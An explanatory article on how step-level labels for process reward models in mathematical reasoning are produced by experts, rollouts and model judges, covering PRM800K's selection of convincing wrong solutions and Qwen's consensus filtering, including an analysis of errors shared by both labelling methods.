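# Directing scarce expert attention when models label most reasoning steps

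## Step labels, who can supply them, and why expert time runs short

Large language models solve mathematical problems by writing out their reasoning in steps, and a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. This is more common on harder problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read 3,400 model-written solutions. Among solutions with a right final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5 percent of those for grade-school word problems and 51.8 percent of those for Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level problems.

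A step label records whether one step of a written solution is correct. Researchers train a process reward model (PRM) on these labels to score each step of new solutions. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several candidate solutions, commonly by multiplying each solution's step scores or taking its lowest one. They also use the scores to train other models, rewarding sound reasoning as well as right answers.

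Experts, meaning people with the training needed to judge the steps, give the most trusted labels but have little time for labeling. Many pipelines therefore have models label most of the steps and people label only a chosen part.

### Why labelling stops at the first error

The convention of labelling nothing after the first mistake goes back to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI study that produced PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels from hired labellers. Lightman and colleagues gave two reasons for it. First, it allows a fair comparison with training on final answers alone, because the step labels for a wrong solution add only the location of its first mistake. Second, it limits the labellers' work. Where no answer key exists, a labeller already has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, so marking it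 takes hardly any extra work.

It can also be unclear whether a step that follows an error should count as correct. If a step concludes that x = 2 when x is really 3, the later lines may obey every rule of algebra and still concern the wrong number. Zheng and colleagues considered the correctness of such lines too debatable to label. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead instructs its verifiers to mark every step after the first error as incorrect.

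The convention suits short solutions better than the long reasoning of newer models, which often make a mistake and then correct it. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three PRMs on solutions that all ended in the right answer. One of them, trained on the Math-Shepherd data described below, accepted 79 percent of the error-free solutions but only 27 percent of those with a corrected error. The paper proposes labeling every step. A step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, and one that repairs the mistake or starts a fresh, error-free approach counts as correct.

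First-error labels do make checkers easy to compare. In ProcessBench a checker must name the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions in which it names exactly the right step, and *b* the share of correct solutions that it passes. The ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The main result is usually the average over the benchmark's four subsets. A PRM only scores steps, so researchers add a threshold to identify the error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the predicted error.

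The harmonic mean punishes a checker that is good at only one half of the job. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, gave the same task to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on recent Olympiad problems. The plain average of its two accuracies was 49.4 percent, which sounds like a coin toss. Its F1 was 2.5. Together these figures imply that it passed about 98 percent of the correct solutions and located the error in about 1 percent of the flawed ones. (The name is unfortunate, since the ordinary F1 score combines precision and recall. Pandit and colleagues call this version "balanced F1".)

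### Labels from people

Human labellers do not need to be experts if the problems are easy enough. Lightman and colleagues used high-school-level competition problems. They gave prospective labellers 30 test questions and accepted those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75 percent of the time.

Harder problems require annotators with rarer expertise, and even these experts struggle. The ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an entrance examination, but they hesitated so much over Olympiad problems that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three experts first labeled each solution, and a fourth and fifth were added if needed until three agreed. The researchers discarded the roughly 30 percent of solutions on which three experts never agreed. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts had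 all agreed on slightly under half.

Disagreement is the typical problem with expert labels, but experts also sometimes all miss the same error. In under 1 percent of cases, mostly on Olympiad-level problems, the annotators accepted every step of a solution whose final answer was wrong. These misses were found only by checking final answers against the answer key. The true rate could be higher, because this check would not catch an overlooked error in a solution with a correct final answer.

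Grading reasoning steps takes experts a long time. For *Hard2Verify*, annotators, most of whom held advanced degrees, spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, with three rounds of review. That is about 16 minutes a step, or two and a half hours a solution. At the same rate, a set as large as PRM800K would take about 215,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work for one person. The comparison is rough because the problems behind PRM800K are much easier to grade, but developers now want labels for harder problems.

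### Labels from rollouts

A program can produce a rollout label without anyone reading the step. It cuts the solution off after that step, has a model (the "completer") finish it several times, and compares each final answer with the known one. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) built a training set this way and defined two versions of the label. If *k* of *N* continuations reach the right answer, the hard label is "correct" when *k* is at least 1 and "wrong" when *k* is 0. The soft label is *k*/*N*.

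An invented example shows how this can go astray. A teacher has three boxes of 12 pencils, throws away 6 broken ones and divides the rest equally between two classes. How many does each class get? The answer is 15. A model writes:

1. 3 × 12 = 36.
2. 36 − 6 = 32.
3. 32 ÷ 2 = 16.

The program cuts the solution off after step 2 and samples eight continuations. Six continue from 32 and answer 16. The other two correct the error without saying so, writing 30 ÷ 2 = 15 as though the previous line had read 30. The soft label for step 2 is 2/8, or 0.25, and the hard label is "correct". If no continuation from step 3 reaches the right answer, the hard labels place the first error at step 3, although it occurred at step 2.

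In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this over-estimation and also report the reverse. A weak completer may fail to reach the right answer from a correct step, and the label then puts the error too early. When they compared rollout labels with the expert labels in ProcessBench, early placements clustered on problems that the completer seldom solved. With a stronger completer, late placements clustered on problems that it usually solved, because a capable model is also good at correcting errors in the steps it is given.

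Under the hard rule, sampling more continuations makes this problem worse. If each continuation from step 2 has a one-in-four chance of repairing the subtraction, the chance that at least one of N continuations does so, making the label "correct", is 1 − 0.75^N. That is 68 percent with four continuations, 90 percent with eight and 99 percent with sixteen. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on 160 grade-school steps that they had labelled by hand. Hard labels were 86 percent accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more, and they suspected false positives were the cause.

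The soft label avoids the ratchet, but a low value is ambiguous, because a correct step in a very hard problem may also lead to the right answer only one time in four. Ding and colleagues deal with this by dividing the soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole problem and capping the result at 1. If the completer always solves the pencil problem from scratch, step 2 keeps its 0.25. The correct step in the hard problem also starts at 0.25, but its label rises to 1 if the completer solves that problem a quarter of the time.

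The underlying problem, according to Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, is that a rollout measures the chance of future success, while a PRM should judge the step already written. A step's correctness should not depend on which completer continues from it, but when Yang and colleagues had two completers label the same 1,000 solutions, the labels matched on only 79 percent of the steps. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, checked hard labels from seven completers against the human labels in PRM800K and found them 61 to 67 percent accurate. That is far below the 86 percent in *Math-Shepherd*. I think harder problems explain much of the gap, though the completers also differed.

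Rollouts reduce human labelling but take a lot of computation. Running eight continuations from each step of a ten-step solution produces 80 partial solutions, and Yang and colleagues used about 23,040 GPU hours to label roughly a million steps. Rollouts also require a known final answer, which rules out most proofs.

### Labels from judges

A judge label comes from a language model that reads the solution and marks the first error. This method needs no answer key and uses far fewer model calls. On the pencil problem, any competent judge would mark step 2.

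On hard material, judges typically err by being too lenient. Pandit and colleagues ranked their judges from strongest to weakest and found that the weaker ones marked nearly every step correct. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, April 2026) describes two ways in which judges pass flawed Olympiad proofs. Sometimes the judge repeats the faulty argument and endorses it. At other times it invents the missing justification and passes the proof without reporting the gap. The second behaviour is much the same as the silent repair in the two rollouts above, which matters for any pipeline that treats a judge and a set of rollouts as independent evidence.

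Telling the judge to be strict can instead make it reject correct proofs. A prompt that demanded step-by-step checking had this effect on models, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 percent. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working line by line can miss the wider structure that explains an odd-looking step. If so, judges may be poorly suited to labeling individual steps.

Models can also miss errors when the material is unfamiliar to them. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that a standard judge caught 8 of 10 invalid research-level proofs. The two it missed relied on false mathematical facts that were unknown to the model and presented in a rigorous-looking argument. A stricter procedure, which made the model trace the outside knowledge behind each step, caught all ten. Ten proofs are too few to establish a rate, but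 a specialist would be well placed to notice errors of this kind.

### What to do with a disputed step

In the earlier example, 36 − 6 = 32, the hard rollout label is "correct" and the judge's label is "wrong". An expert, if asked, would agree with the judge's label. The pipeline's developers can do four things.

They can trust one source throughout. Trusting the rollouts would train the PRM to accept the subtraction. If they trust the judge instead, this step gets the right label, but the labels on all the other steps will reflect the judge's leniency.

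One option is to discard the solution, as Zhang and colleagues do whenever rollouts and a judge disagree about where the first error is. This takes no expert time, but it removes useful training examples, because a PRM should learn to catch the errors that capable models correct as they continue a solution.

One option is to get another machine label. More continuations will not help under the hard rule, because they can never change a "correct" label to "wrong". A second judge might help, or the same judge with different instructions. Naik and colleagues gave each proof to a model twelve times, using eight different prompts, and accepted it if at least eight of the twelve verdicts were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of a small open model from 75.5 to 85.2 percent.

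Or they can ask an expert, who would resolve the pencil problem immediately but might need 15 minutes to check one step of an Olympiad proof.

All four options require the two machine labels to disagree. If the judge had also silently repaired the subtraction, both labels would have been "correct", and the shared error would have gone into the training data unreviewed.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses "semi-automated" for pipelines that mix human and machine labels. The term covers very different arrangements, which vary in who labels the selected items and in whether the selection saves human hours or only computation. A pipeline may select difficult items carefully and then send them to a larger model, so that no expert looks at them. *SCAN* reports good labels using 6 percent of the inference computation that rollouts usually need, but this saves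 no expert time because its labelling procedure never used an expert.

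## PRM800K: showing people the wrong solutions that fool the model

Large-scale targeted step labelling starts with OpenAI's PRM800K. People supplied every label, but a model's scores were used to select the solutions they read. Lightman and colleagues had a limited labelling budget and did not want to use it on obvious mistakes, since a PRM learns little from errors it already catches. They therefore showed labellers the wrong solutions that their current PRM scored highest.

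A smaller DeepMind project had already focused its labelling on difficult problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had a model answer each grade-school problem many times and sent the problem to annotators only if the most common answer was wrong. The annotators then read three of the model's solutions to it, whether or not they were wrong. The final training set held 1,560 solutions. PRM800K has about 50 times as many, and its solutions were selected individually.

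### The selection loop

Lightman and colleagues collected the first 5 percent of the labels, about 40,000, by a different method. Labellers rated each of several candidates for the next step of a solution. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen good candidate, or from a step the labeller wrote if all the candidates were bad. This was slow because many candidates were near-duplicates and some solutions continued through reasonable steps without getting much closer to an answer.

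In the second phase, which produced the other 95 percent, a model wrote whole solutions in advance and labellers stopped at the first bad step. The work ran in ten rounds, which the paper calls generations. Each round went as follows:

1. The generator, a model fine-tuned from GPT-4, writes N solutions to each problem.
2. A program compares the final answers with the answer key and keeps the solutions that got the answer wrong.
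3. The current PRM scores these solutions, and the program ranks them.
4. Labellers read the K highest-scored solutions and mark each step up to the first error.
5. The researchers retrain the PRM with the new labels and begin the next round.

K can be a quota for each problem or for the whole dataset. A per-problem quota spreads the labels evenly, while a dataset-wide quota gives more of them to problems on which the PRM accepts many wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues tried both but could not afford to compare them at full scale.

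Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct and makes progress, a negative step is wrong or unreasonable, and a neutral step is either ambiguous or correct but no nearer to the answer. The neutral mark let the researchers decide later how to treat ambiguous steps, and the decision made little difference. When the finished PRM chose one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, its choice had the right answer for 78.2 percent of the problems with neutral counted as correct, and for 77.4 percent with neutral counted as wrong.

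### What a high score on a wrong answer proves

The ranking uses the product of the PRM's step scores, each of which is the probability that the step is correct:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution's score is the product of the PRM's scores for its steps. No step can score above 1, so if a solution scores 0.9, every step scored at least 0.9. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, because sound steps would have led to the right answer. Labellers stop at the first wrong step. The PRM gave that step at least 0.9 too, so they record a mistake that the PRM made without having to label the rest.

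In one of the paper's examples, the finished PRM accepted a step with a counting error. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The problem is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The model correctly counted 5 × 6 = 30 possible outcomes. It then reasoned that the two must have exchanged the same colour and that there are five colours, so five outcomes are favourable and the answer is 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob holds two balls of that colour and can return either one, so ten outcomes are favourable and the answer is 1/3. Comparing 1/6 with the answer key shows that the solution is wrong, and a person can then find the mistake.

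The pencil solution from the previous section, which contains the error 36 − 6 = 32, also ends in a wrong answer, but it would probably rank too low for anyone to see it. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the project, Lightman (2023) said that the PRM was very good at catching single arithmetic slips.

The argument is weaker for solutions with low scores, and on some problems even the best-scored wrong solution may have one, because the program simply takes the top of a ranking. PRM800K includes a solution from a late generation that the PRM had scored at about 0.01, so the labeller who read it was probably confirming what the score already indicated. Multiplying the probabilities also lowers the scores of long solutions. Five steps at 0.97 each give 0.86, while twenty give 0.54. Lightman and colleagues mention this as a slight bias in how the PRM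 compares solutions. The program used the same score to choose what the labellers read, so the dataset is presumably tilted towards shorter solutions as well.

This way of selecting solutions depends on knowing the final answer. Without an answer key, the program could only pick the solutions with the highest scores. If the PRM is any good, most of those are correct, so labellers would spend their time agreeing with it. Step labels themselves need no answer key, and in his talk Lightman gave this as a reason to expect the approach to suit proofs. The selection rule is harder to apply to proofs because they have no final answer to compare. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that selects solutions on which the PRM is uncertain. This requires no answer key, but the labels come from another model.

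### The labellers and the cost of checking them

The labellers were experts by the standard of the high-school problems they worked on. Lightman said the team ended up recruiting doctoral students in mathematics and physics, who wanted work similar to a teaching assistant's at slightly better pay. He expected recruitment to get harder and more expensive as the mathematics became more difficult.

Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. The answer could help them notice their own misunderstandings, while a worked solution might have biased them towards one approach.

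The researchers kept checking labellers after they passed the entrance test. Each generation included 10 to 20 control problems, for which the researchers had already marked the steps that a labeller could reasonably call wrong. These problems appeared at random among the labellers' ordinary work. The researchers dropped people whose accuracy fell too far and used the common mistakes to write training material for the rest.

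Checking of this kind uses up labels. The project collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After the researchers removed the control questions and the steps that labellers could not complete, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained for training, covering some 12,000 problems, so roughly a quarter of the labels were lost. Uesato and colleagues lost a similar share for a different reason. They accepted 21 of 91 candidates as annotators, later found that four of the 21 disagreed too often with the others, and discarded those four people's work, which was 21 percent of the training data. Anyone planning to buy expert labels should probably budget for losses on this scale.

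### What the rule leaves out

The second phase changed the make-up of the data considerably.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% |
| Steps marked correct | 58.6% | 74.1% |

Selection explains only part of the drop in the first row. In phase 1, labellers kept steering each solution back to a good step, so most solutions were bound to reach a correct answer. Phase 2 would have included some correct solutions even under a perfect selection rule, because the researchers added a few by hand. Others were included because the automatic grader had wrongly rejected their answers.

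The second row shows that a dataset of mostly wrong solutions can still consist mainly of correct steps, because a convincing wrong solution usually contains much sound reasoning before its first error. Lightman and colleagues also wanted an outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether a whole solution is right or wrong. They considered PRM800K too skewed toward wrong solutions for this, so they drew a separate set of 100 random solutions per problem.

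The most important omission is flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. The answer check removes these solutions before the PRM's score matters, so labellers see them only by accident. If the pencil solution had silently corrected its error and finished with 15, nobody would have looked at it. These errors most concerned Uesato and colleagues because an answer key cannot catch them, and the ProcessBench labels show how common they are on Olympiad-level problems.

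People also find these errors harder to label. On the training problems, which the model usually got wrong, Uesato and colleagues' annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92 percent of the time. On solutions with right answers, they agreed 87 percent of the time about whether the reasoning contained any error, but most of those solutions were fine, so two annotators would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.915 in the first case and 0.34 in the second. Part of the gap may arise because the annotators answered a different question in each case. Uesato and colleagues attribute the gap to subtlety, since faulty reasoning that reaches a right answer often lacks the clear-cut mistake that usually lies behind a wrong one.

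There is some evidence that a PRM trained mostly on wrong-answer solutions still learns to catch bad reasoning that leads to a right answer. Lightman and colleagues trained small outcome reward models on two sets of labels for the same solutions. In one set, a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right. In the other, it counted as correct if their large PRM accepted every step. The second set produced noticeably better models. They attribute this to the large PRM rejecting some solutions that had reached the right answer by bad reasoning, but they did not have people check how many of those rejections were correct.

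The rule also does not select for false alarms, where the PRM rejects a correct step, because a solution that contains one gets a low score and drops down the ranking. Every solution came from a single generator, so mistakes typical of other models are missing unless this generator made them too.

Even so, PRM800K became a standard training set for later comparisons. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found that PRMs trained on rollout labels were much worse at locating the wrong step than one trained on PRM800K's human labels.

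### Estimating the gain

The full-scale project could not show whether choosing solutions this way saved any labelling. The finished PRM scored 78.2 percent, compared with 72.4 percent for the outcome reward model and 69.6 percent for taking the most common answer, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the selection rule. That would have required a second set of human labels on randomly chosen solutions. Lightman said in his talk that the team could afford only one full-scale run and did not know whether the selection had helped.

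The researchers simulated the missing comparison with smaller models, whose initial training had used about 200 times less computing power. The large PRM labelled solutions in place of people.

The researchers first trained a small selector PRM on one solution per problem, then used it to score 1,000 solutions to each problem. They selected a fixed number per problem, up to 200. Of these, 80 percent were the highest-scored solutions with wrong answers. The other 20 percent were the highest-scored solutions that remained, whatever their answers, so that the data would not lean too heavily towards wrong solutions.

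The large PRM then labelled the chosen solutions up to the first error. It tended to be slightly too generous, so the researchers counted a step as wrong whenever the large PRM put the chance of an error above 20 percent. They trained new small PRMs on these labels and others on randomly chosen solutions labelled the same way. They tested each PRM by having it pick the best of 500 solutions to a problem.

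Lightman and colleagues compared the slopes of lines fitted to the two sets of results and estimated that selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. Taken at face value, this means 100 selected solutions would train a PRM as well as 260 random ones. In the talk, Lightman described the selected version's performance as "a little bit better, but not a lot better". The two descriptions are compatible because accuracy in these experiments rose slowly as the data multiplied, so a modest improvement can require many extra labels.

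The experiment used no human labellers, and nobody measured this gain in hours of work. Labelling 2.6 times fewer solutions need not take 2.6 times less time. A labeller can stop almost at once when the second line contains an obvious mistake, but a convincing solution takes longer because the labeller has to follow sound reasoning up to a mistake that is hard to see. On the other hand, a random sample includes many correct solutions, which labellers must read to the end. The released data include how long each solution took to label, but Lightman and colleagues published no comparison of hours.

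The stand-in labeller could also have distorted the result in the other direction, making the selected solutions seem less useful than they would have been with human labellers. Selection gathers the solutions most likely to fool a PRM, so the large PRM may have labelled every step correct in some of them, even though the final answer was known to be wrong. Human labellers could see the final answer and knew that there was an error to find.

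The simulation also differed from the procedure used to build PRM800K. It used a selector trained once on very little data and reserved a fifth of the places for solutions chosen regardless of whether their answers were correct. The real project retrained its PRM between generations and showed labellers almost only solutions with wrong answers. The 2.6-fold figure is decent evidence that showing people convincing errors can save labels, but it does not show how many labels OpenAI saved.

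### Small pools and unstable retraining

The selected data did slightly worse than the trend predicted at 200 solutions per problem, the largest amount tested. Lightman and colleagues suspect the selected solutions lacked variety, since 200 is a fifth of the pool of 1,000.

A pool could run out of wrong solutions to choose from. At this size, the rule calls for 160 wrong solutions per problem. If the generator solves a problem nine times out of ten, only about 100 of its 1,000 solutions are wrong, so the rule selects all of them, however unconvincing. A larger pool would help, and computer-written solutions are cheap compared with expert labels. But this warning rests on a single point slightly below a fitted line, so it gives no firm ratio of pool size to labeling budget.

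The second warning is about retraining the selector. A selector that never changes keeps choosing solutions with the errors it missed at the start, even after newer models trained on the new labels can detect them. Retraining it along the way should fix this. Lightman and colleagues tried retraining in the small-scale setting, using all the data labelled so far, but the process was unstable for reasons they could not identify. The resulting PRMs were no better than those from a single round of selection. The researchers still expected some form of retraining to help, but said they had no concrete evidence.

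This raises a doubt about PRM800K, which also relied on retraining between its ten generations. The problem may have been limited to the small models, and the full-scale PRM did perform well. But without a full-scale run that kept the same PRM throughout, we can't tell whether the repeated retraining improved the dataset.

Later work applies the idea without people. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a generator to turn correct steps into wrong ones that the PRM will accept, while the PRM learns to detect them. A program labels the altered steps by comparing them with a reference solution. The PRM also trains on errors from earlier versions of the generator so that it can still detect them. Stability was a concern here too, and without the two measures added to steady the training, the accuracy of a model guided by the PRM fell from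 85.2 to 78.4 percent.

The finished PRM still accepted solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions did not hold. One used a test for alternating series on a series whose terms do not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator had trouble producing errors of this kind. If so, the PRM had little chance to learn from them.

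## Qwen's consensus filter: keeping what rollouts and a judge agree on

The team behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, tried to train PRMs without any human labels. In their first attempt, Zhang and colleagues had models write six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems, then labelled the steps with rollouts. The resulting PRMs scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, far below one trained on the much smaller PRM800K.

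Qwen's remedy, published in January 2025, was consensus filtering. Rollouts and a judge both label the same solutions, and only the solutions on which the two methods agree go into the training set. No expert reviews the solutions that the filter keeps or removes.

### How the filter works

The main experiment used 860,000 solutions, all written by Qwen models to problems with known answers.

1. A program splits each solution into steps, and a Qwen mathematics model writes eight continuations from each step.
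2. The hard rule turns these continuations into step labels, and the earliest step labelled "wrong" is the first error according to the rollouts.
3. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, acts as judge. It checks the solution paragraph by paragraph and stops at the first error it finds.
4. The program keeps the solution if both methods put the first error at the same step, or if neither finds an error. It discards everything else.

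The filter kept about 40 percent of the solutions, or roughly 344,000. Some later papers reverse this, including Duan and colleagues, who write that the filter removed 40 percent. Anyone estimating costs from that figure would assume that about 1.7 labelled solutions are needed for each one kept, when the number is about 2.5.

Both methods have to label every solution before the program can compare their labels, so the filter does not reduce the compute needed for labelling. Duan and colleagues estimate that Qwen's labels took more than 17 billion generated tokens, based on their own data because Qwen's training set is not public. The filter does reduce the compute needed for training, since it leaves less data to train on.

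### Rollouts, a judge and people compared

Before building the filter, Zhang and colleagues compared label sources by training one PRM on each. The table gives each PRM's F1 on the ProcessBench subsets, which range from grade-school problems (GSM8K) through high-school competition problems (MATH) to two Olympiad-level sets.

| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
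|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The human labels gave the best average with the least data. They also carried over to Olympiad problems, although PRM800K contains only MATH problems. Rollouts did best on grade-school problems and very poorly on hard ones.

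The two accuracies behind each F1 show how the PRMs failed. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on rollouts passed only 54 percent of correct solutions and located 12 percent of errors. The completer may often have failed to finish hard problems from correct steps, which would have produced labels that taught the PRM to reject good work. The PRM trained on judge labels passed 95 percent of correct solutions and located 22 percent of errors, so it seems to have learned the judge's leniency.

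Rollouts and the judge labelled the same 860,000 solutions, so their labels can be compared directly. The comparison with human labels is less clean. PRM800K's solutions came from a different generator, and OpenAI picked most of them because an earlier PRM had wrongly rated them highly. Some of the human labels' ten-point lead over the judge may therefore come from the choice of solutions rather than the labelling. Training on human labels for a sample of Qwen's own solutions would separate the two effects, but nobody has done this.

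A PRM trained on the 40 percent of rollout labels that survived filtering did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all of them, but it only matched the PRM trained on the judge's labels alone. On this evidence, a developer who already has the judge's labels can add rollouts to shrink the training set, but not to improve the PRM.

The team then scaled up to 3 million solutions labelled with rollouts, which the filter cut to 1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why half survived this time instead of 40 percent. They used both sets to compare hard and soft labels. Before filtering, the choice made little difference, and they suspect that noise was hiding the effect. After filtering, hard labels did much better.

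The Qwen team offers two reasons. A correct step in a difficult problem may get a soft label of only 3/8, and a PRM trained on that label learns to give correct steps low scores. Eight continuations are also too few to estimate a probability well. A further test on the 3 million solutions supports the first reason. The PRM got worse each time the team required more of the eight continuations to succeed before calling a step correct. The most lenient rule therefore worked best, even though it can accept a wrong step when a continuation repairs the error.

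Qwen's released PRM, with 7 billion parameters, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. The judge that helped label its training data, a model ten times larger, scored 61.2 when asked to find the errors itself. The PRM may have done better because training on many agreed labels averages out the judge's occasional mistakes. It is hard to say how much the filter contributed, because the released PRM had far more training data than the PRMs in the table, and Zhang and colleagues did not train a PRM on judge labels alone at that scale.

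### Why picking answers gave a different ranking

Developers had usually tested PRMs by having them pick one of several finished solutions and checking its final answer. Zhang and colleagues ran this test with eight solutions per problem, a setup known as best-of-8, and the PRMs' ranking reversed. Averaged over seven sets of problems, the PRM trained on rollouts scored 65.9 percent, the one trained on judge labels 65.3, and the one trained on human labels 64.9.

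Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A PRM that correctly gives such a solution a low score may select one with a wrong answer instead and lose a point, while a PRM that misses the fault selects the flawed solution and gains the point. The team had people check a random sample of right-answer solutions from its own model and found, as the ProcessBench experts had, that such faults are more common in harder problems.

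Rollout labels also suit the best-of-8 test because they estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, which is what the test rewards. Consistent with this, PRMs trained on rollouts chose best when the team scored each solution by its last step alone, while PRMs trained on judge or human labels did better when the team multiplied the step scores or took the lowest. Four published PRMs had also drifted from checking reasoning towards checking answers. In more than 40 percent of solutions, they gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually just states the answer.

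Qwen's 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model scored 68.9 percent on best-of-8, almost level with the 69.3 percent of the filtered PRM of the same size. But on ProcessBench it scored 38.9, while the PRM scored 78.3.

The reversed ranking is weak evidence, because only one percentage point separates first place from third and all three PRMs did worse than picking the most common of the eight answers, which scored 66.2. The test does show that best-of-8 scores barely differ between label sources that are 16 points apart on ProcessBench. A team that relied on best-of-8 would have concluded that human labels were not worth paying for.

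### What happens to the disputed solutions

In the main experiment, the filter discarded about 516,000 solutions. Having experts review them all would be impractical, since it would take more than 50,000 hours even at six minutes each, which is optimistic for anything beyond school mathematics. But the filter doesn't send experts even a few. DeepSeek's team, by contrast, sent unresolved proofs to mathematicians for its proof-checking model, DeepSeekMath-V2.

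Whether discarding solutions does harm depends on which ones the two methods disagree on. Completers fail to reach the right answer from correct steps mostly on problems they seldom solve, and judges are most lenient on hard material, so the discarded solutions are probably harder than those kept. This inference is fairly safe, but Zhang and colleagues do not report what share of solutions survives the filter at each difficulty level.

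*PACT* (2026), a project that trains models to diagnose patients through dialogue, acknowledges that its filter may also favour easy cases. It generates four dialogues from each medical record and drops the record if two or more fail to reach the right diagnosis, which removed 957 records. Unlike Qwen's filter, PACT's compares dialogues with a known answer rather than a second opinion.

The filter handles solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning especially badly. The original solution succeeded despite the faulty step, so at least one of eight new continuations from that step often will too, and the rollouts then find no error. If the judge spots the fault, the two methods disagree and the filter discards the solution. If the judge misses it, the methods agree and the solution enters the training set marked as error-free. The filter can keep such a solution with the right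 label only if all eight continuations fail from a step where the original succeeded.

The results don't support the strong theoretical case that the filter should produce a PRM that is weak on hard problems and blind to this type of fault. The released 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 66.3 on Omni-MATH, compared with 44.3 for the PRM trained on PRM800K. It also located the error in 56 percent of the 259 Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench that have right answers but wrong steps, twice the share for the PRM trained on PRM800K. Presumably bad reasoning looks much the same whether or not the answer is right, and a PRM can learn to recognize it from solutions with wrong answers.

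This is good evidence that the filter's losses were tolerable, but it does not show that they were small. The obvious experiment would be to have experts label a few thousand of the disputed solutions, add them to the training set and see whether the PRM improves. Zhang and colleagues did not run it, and they list the use of existing human labels alongside the filter as an unexplored question. ProcessBench also excludes solutions on which its experts could not agree, so it provides little evidence about the most contentious cases.

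### Errors that both methods make

A filter of this kind can only remove errors that cause a disagreement. Simple arithmetic shows how much that leaves behind.

Suppose two methods each label a step "correct" or "wrong". The first method errs on a share *a* of the steps, the second on a share *b*, and both err together on a share *j*. With only two possible labels, the methods disagree exactly when one of them errs and the other does not, so

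disputed = a + b − 2j

and they agree on the rest. The agreed labels are wrong when both methods erred, so

share of agreed labels that are wrong = j / (1 − a − b + 2j)

If one method mislabels 20 percent of steps and the other 10 percent, and their errors are independent, both mislabel 0.20 × 0.10 = 2 percent of steps. The share is higher if they tend to mislabel the same steps, and it reaches its maximum of 10 percent when the first method mislabels every step that the second does.

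| Both methods wrong | Labels disputed | Agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 26% | 2.7% |
| 6% | 18% | 7.3% |
| 10% (the maximum) | 10% | 11.1% |

When the errors are independent, the filter turns labels with error rates of 20 and 10 percent into a set with an error rate under 3 percent. Most of that benefit is lost when both methods err on the same 6 percent of steps. In the last row, the filtered labels are worse than the better method's own labels, because the filter has removed only steps that the better method labelled correctly. At these error rates, the break-even point is 8.75 percent shared errors.

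The middle column shows a problem for anyone running such a pipeline. As the rollouts and the judge make more of the same errors, they disagree less often and the filter keeps more data. The pipeline therefore appears to improve as its output gets worse, and no one can detect this from the machine labels alone.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the joint error rate through the correlation ρ between the two sets of errors:

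j = ab + ρ √(a(1 − a)) √(b(1 − b))

They apply it to false claims that two models both accept, but the formula holds for any pair of error rates. For error rates of 20 and 10 percent, it reduces to j = 0.02 + 0.12ρ. The middle row of the table then corresponds to a correlation ρ of 0.33, and the break-even point to one of about 0.56.

Qwen's filter has some extra protection against shared errors because it compares where each method locates the first error, not just whether it finds one. Two methods that are both wrong may still mark different steps, in which case the filter discards the solution. But if both miss the error, they agree that the solution is correct, and the filter keeps it. Shared errors should therefore be concentrated among the solutions that the filter passes as fully correct.

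Qwen's two methods named different locations in 60 percent of the solutions. At least one method is wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least 60 percent, and the worse method must have mislabelled at least 30 percent of all the solutions. Zhang and colleagues judged the filter by the PRM it produced and did not have people check a sample of the labels it kept, so the number of wrong labels among them is unknown.

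### Filters that need no judge

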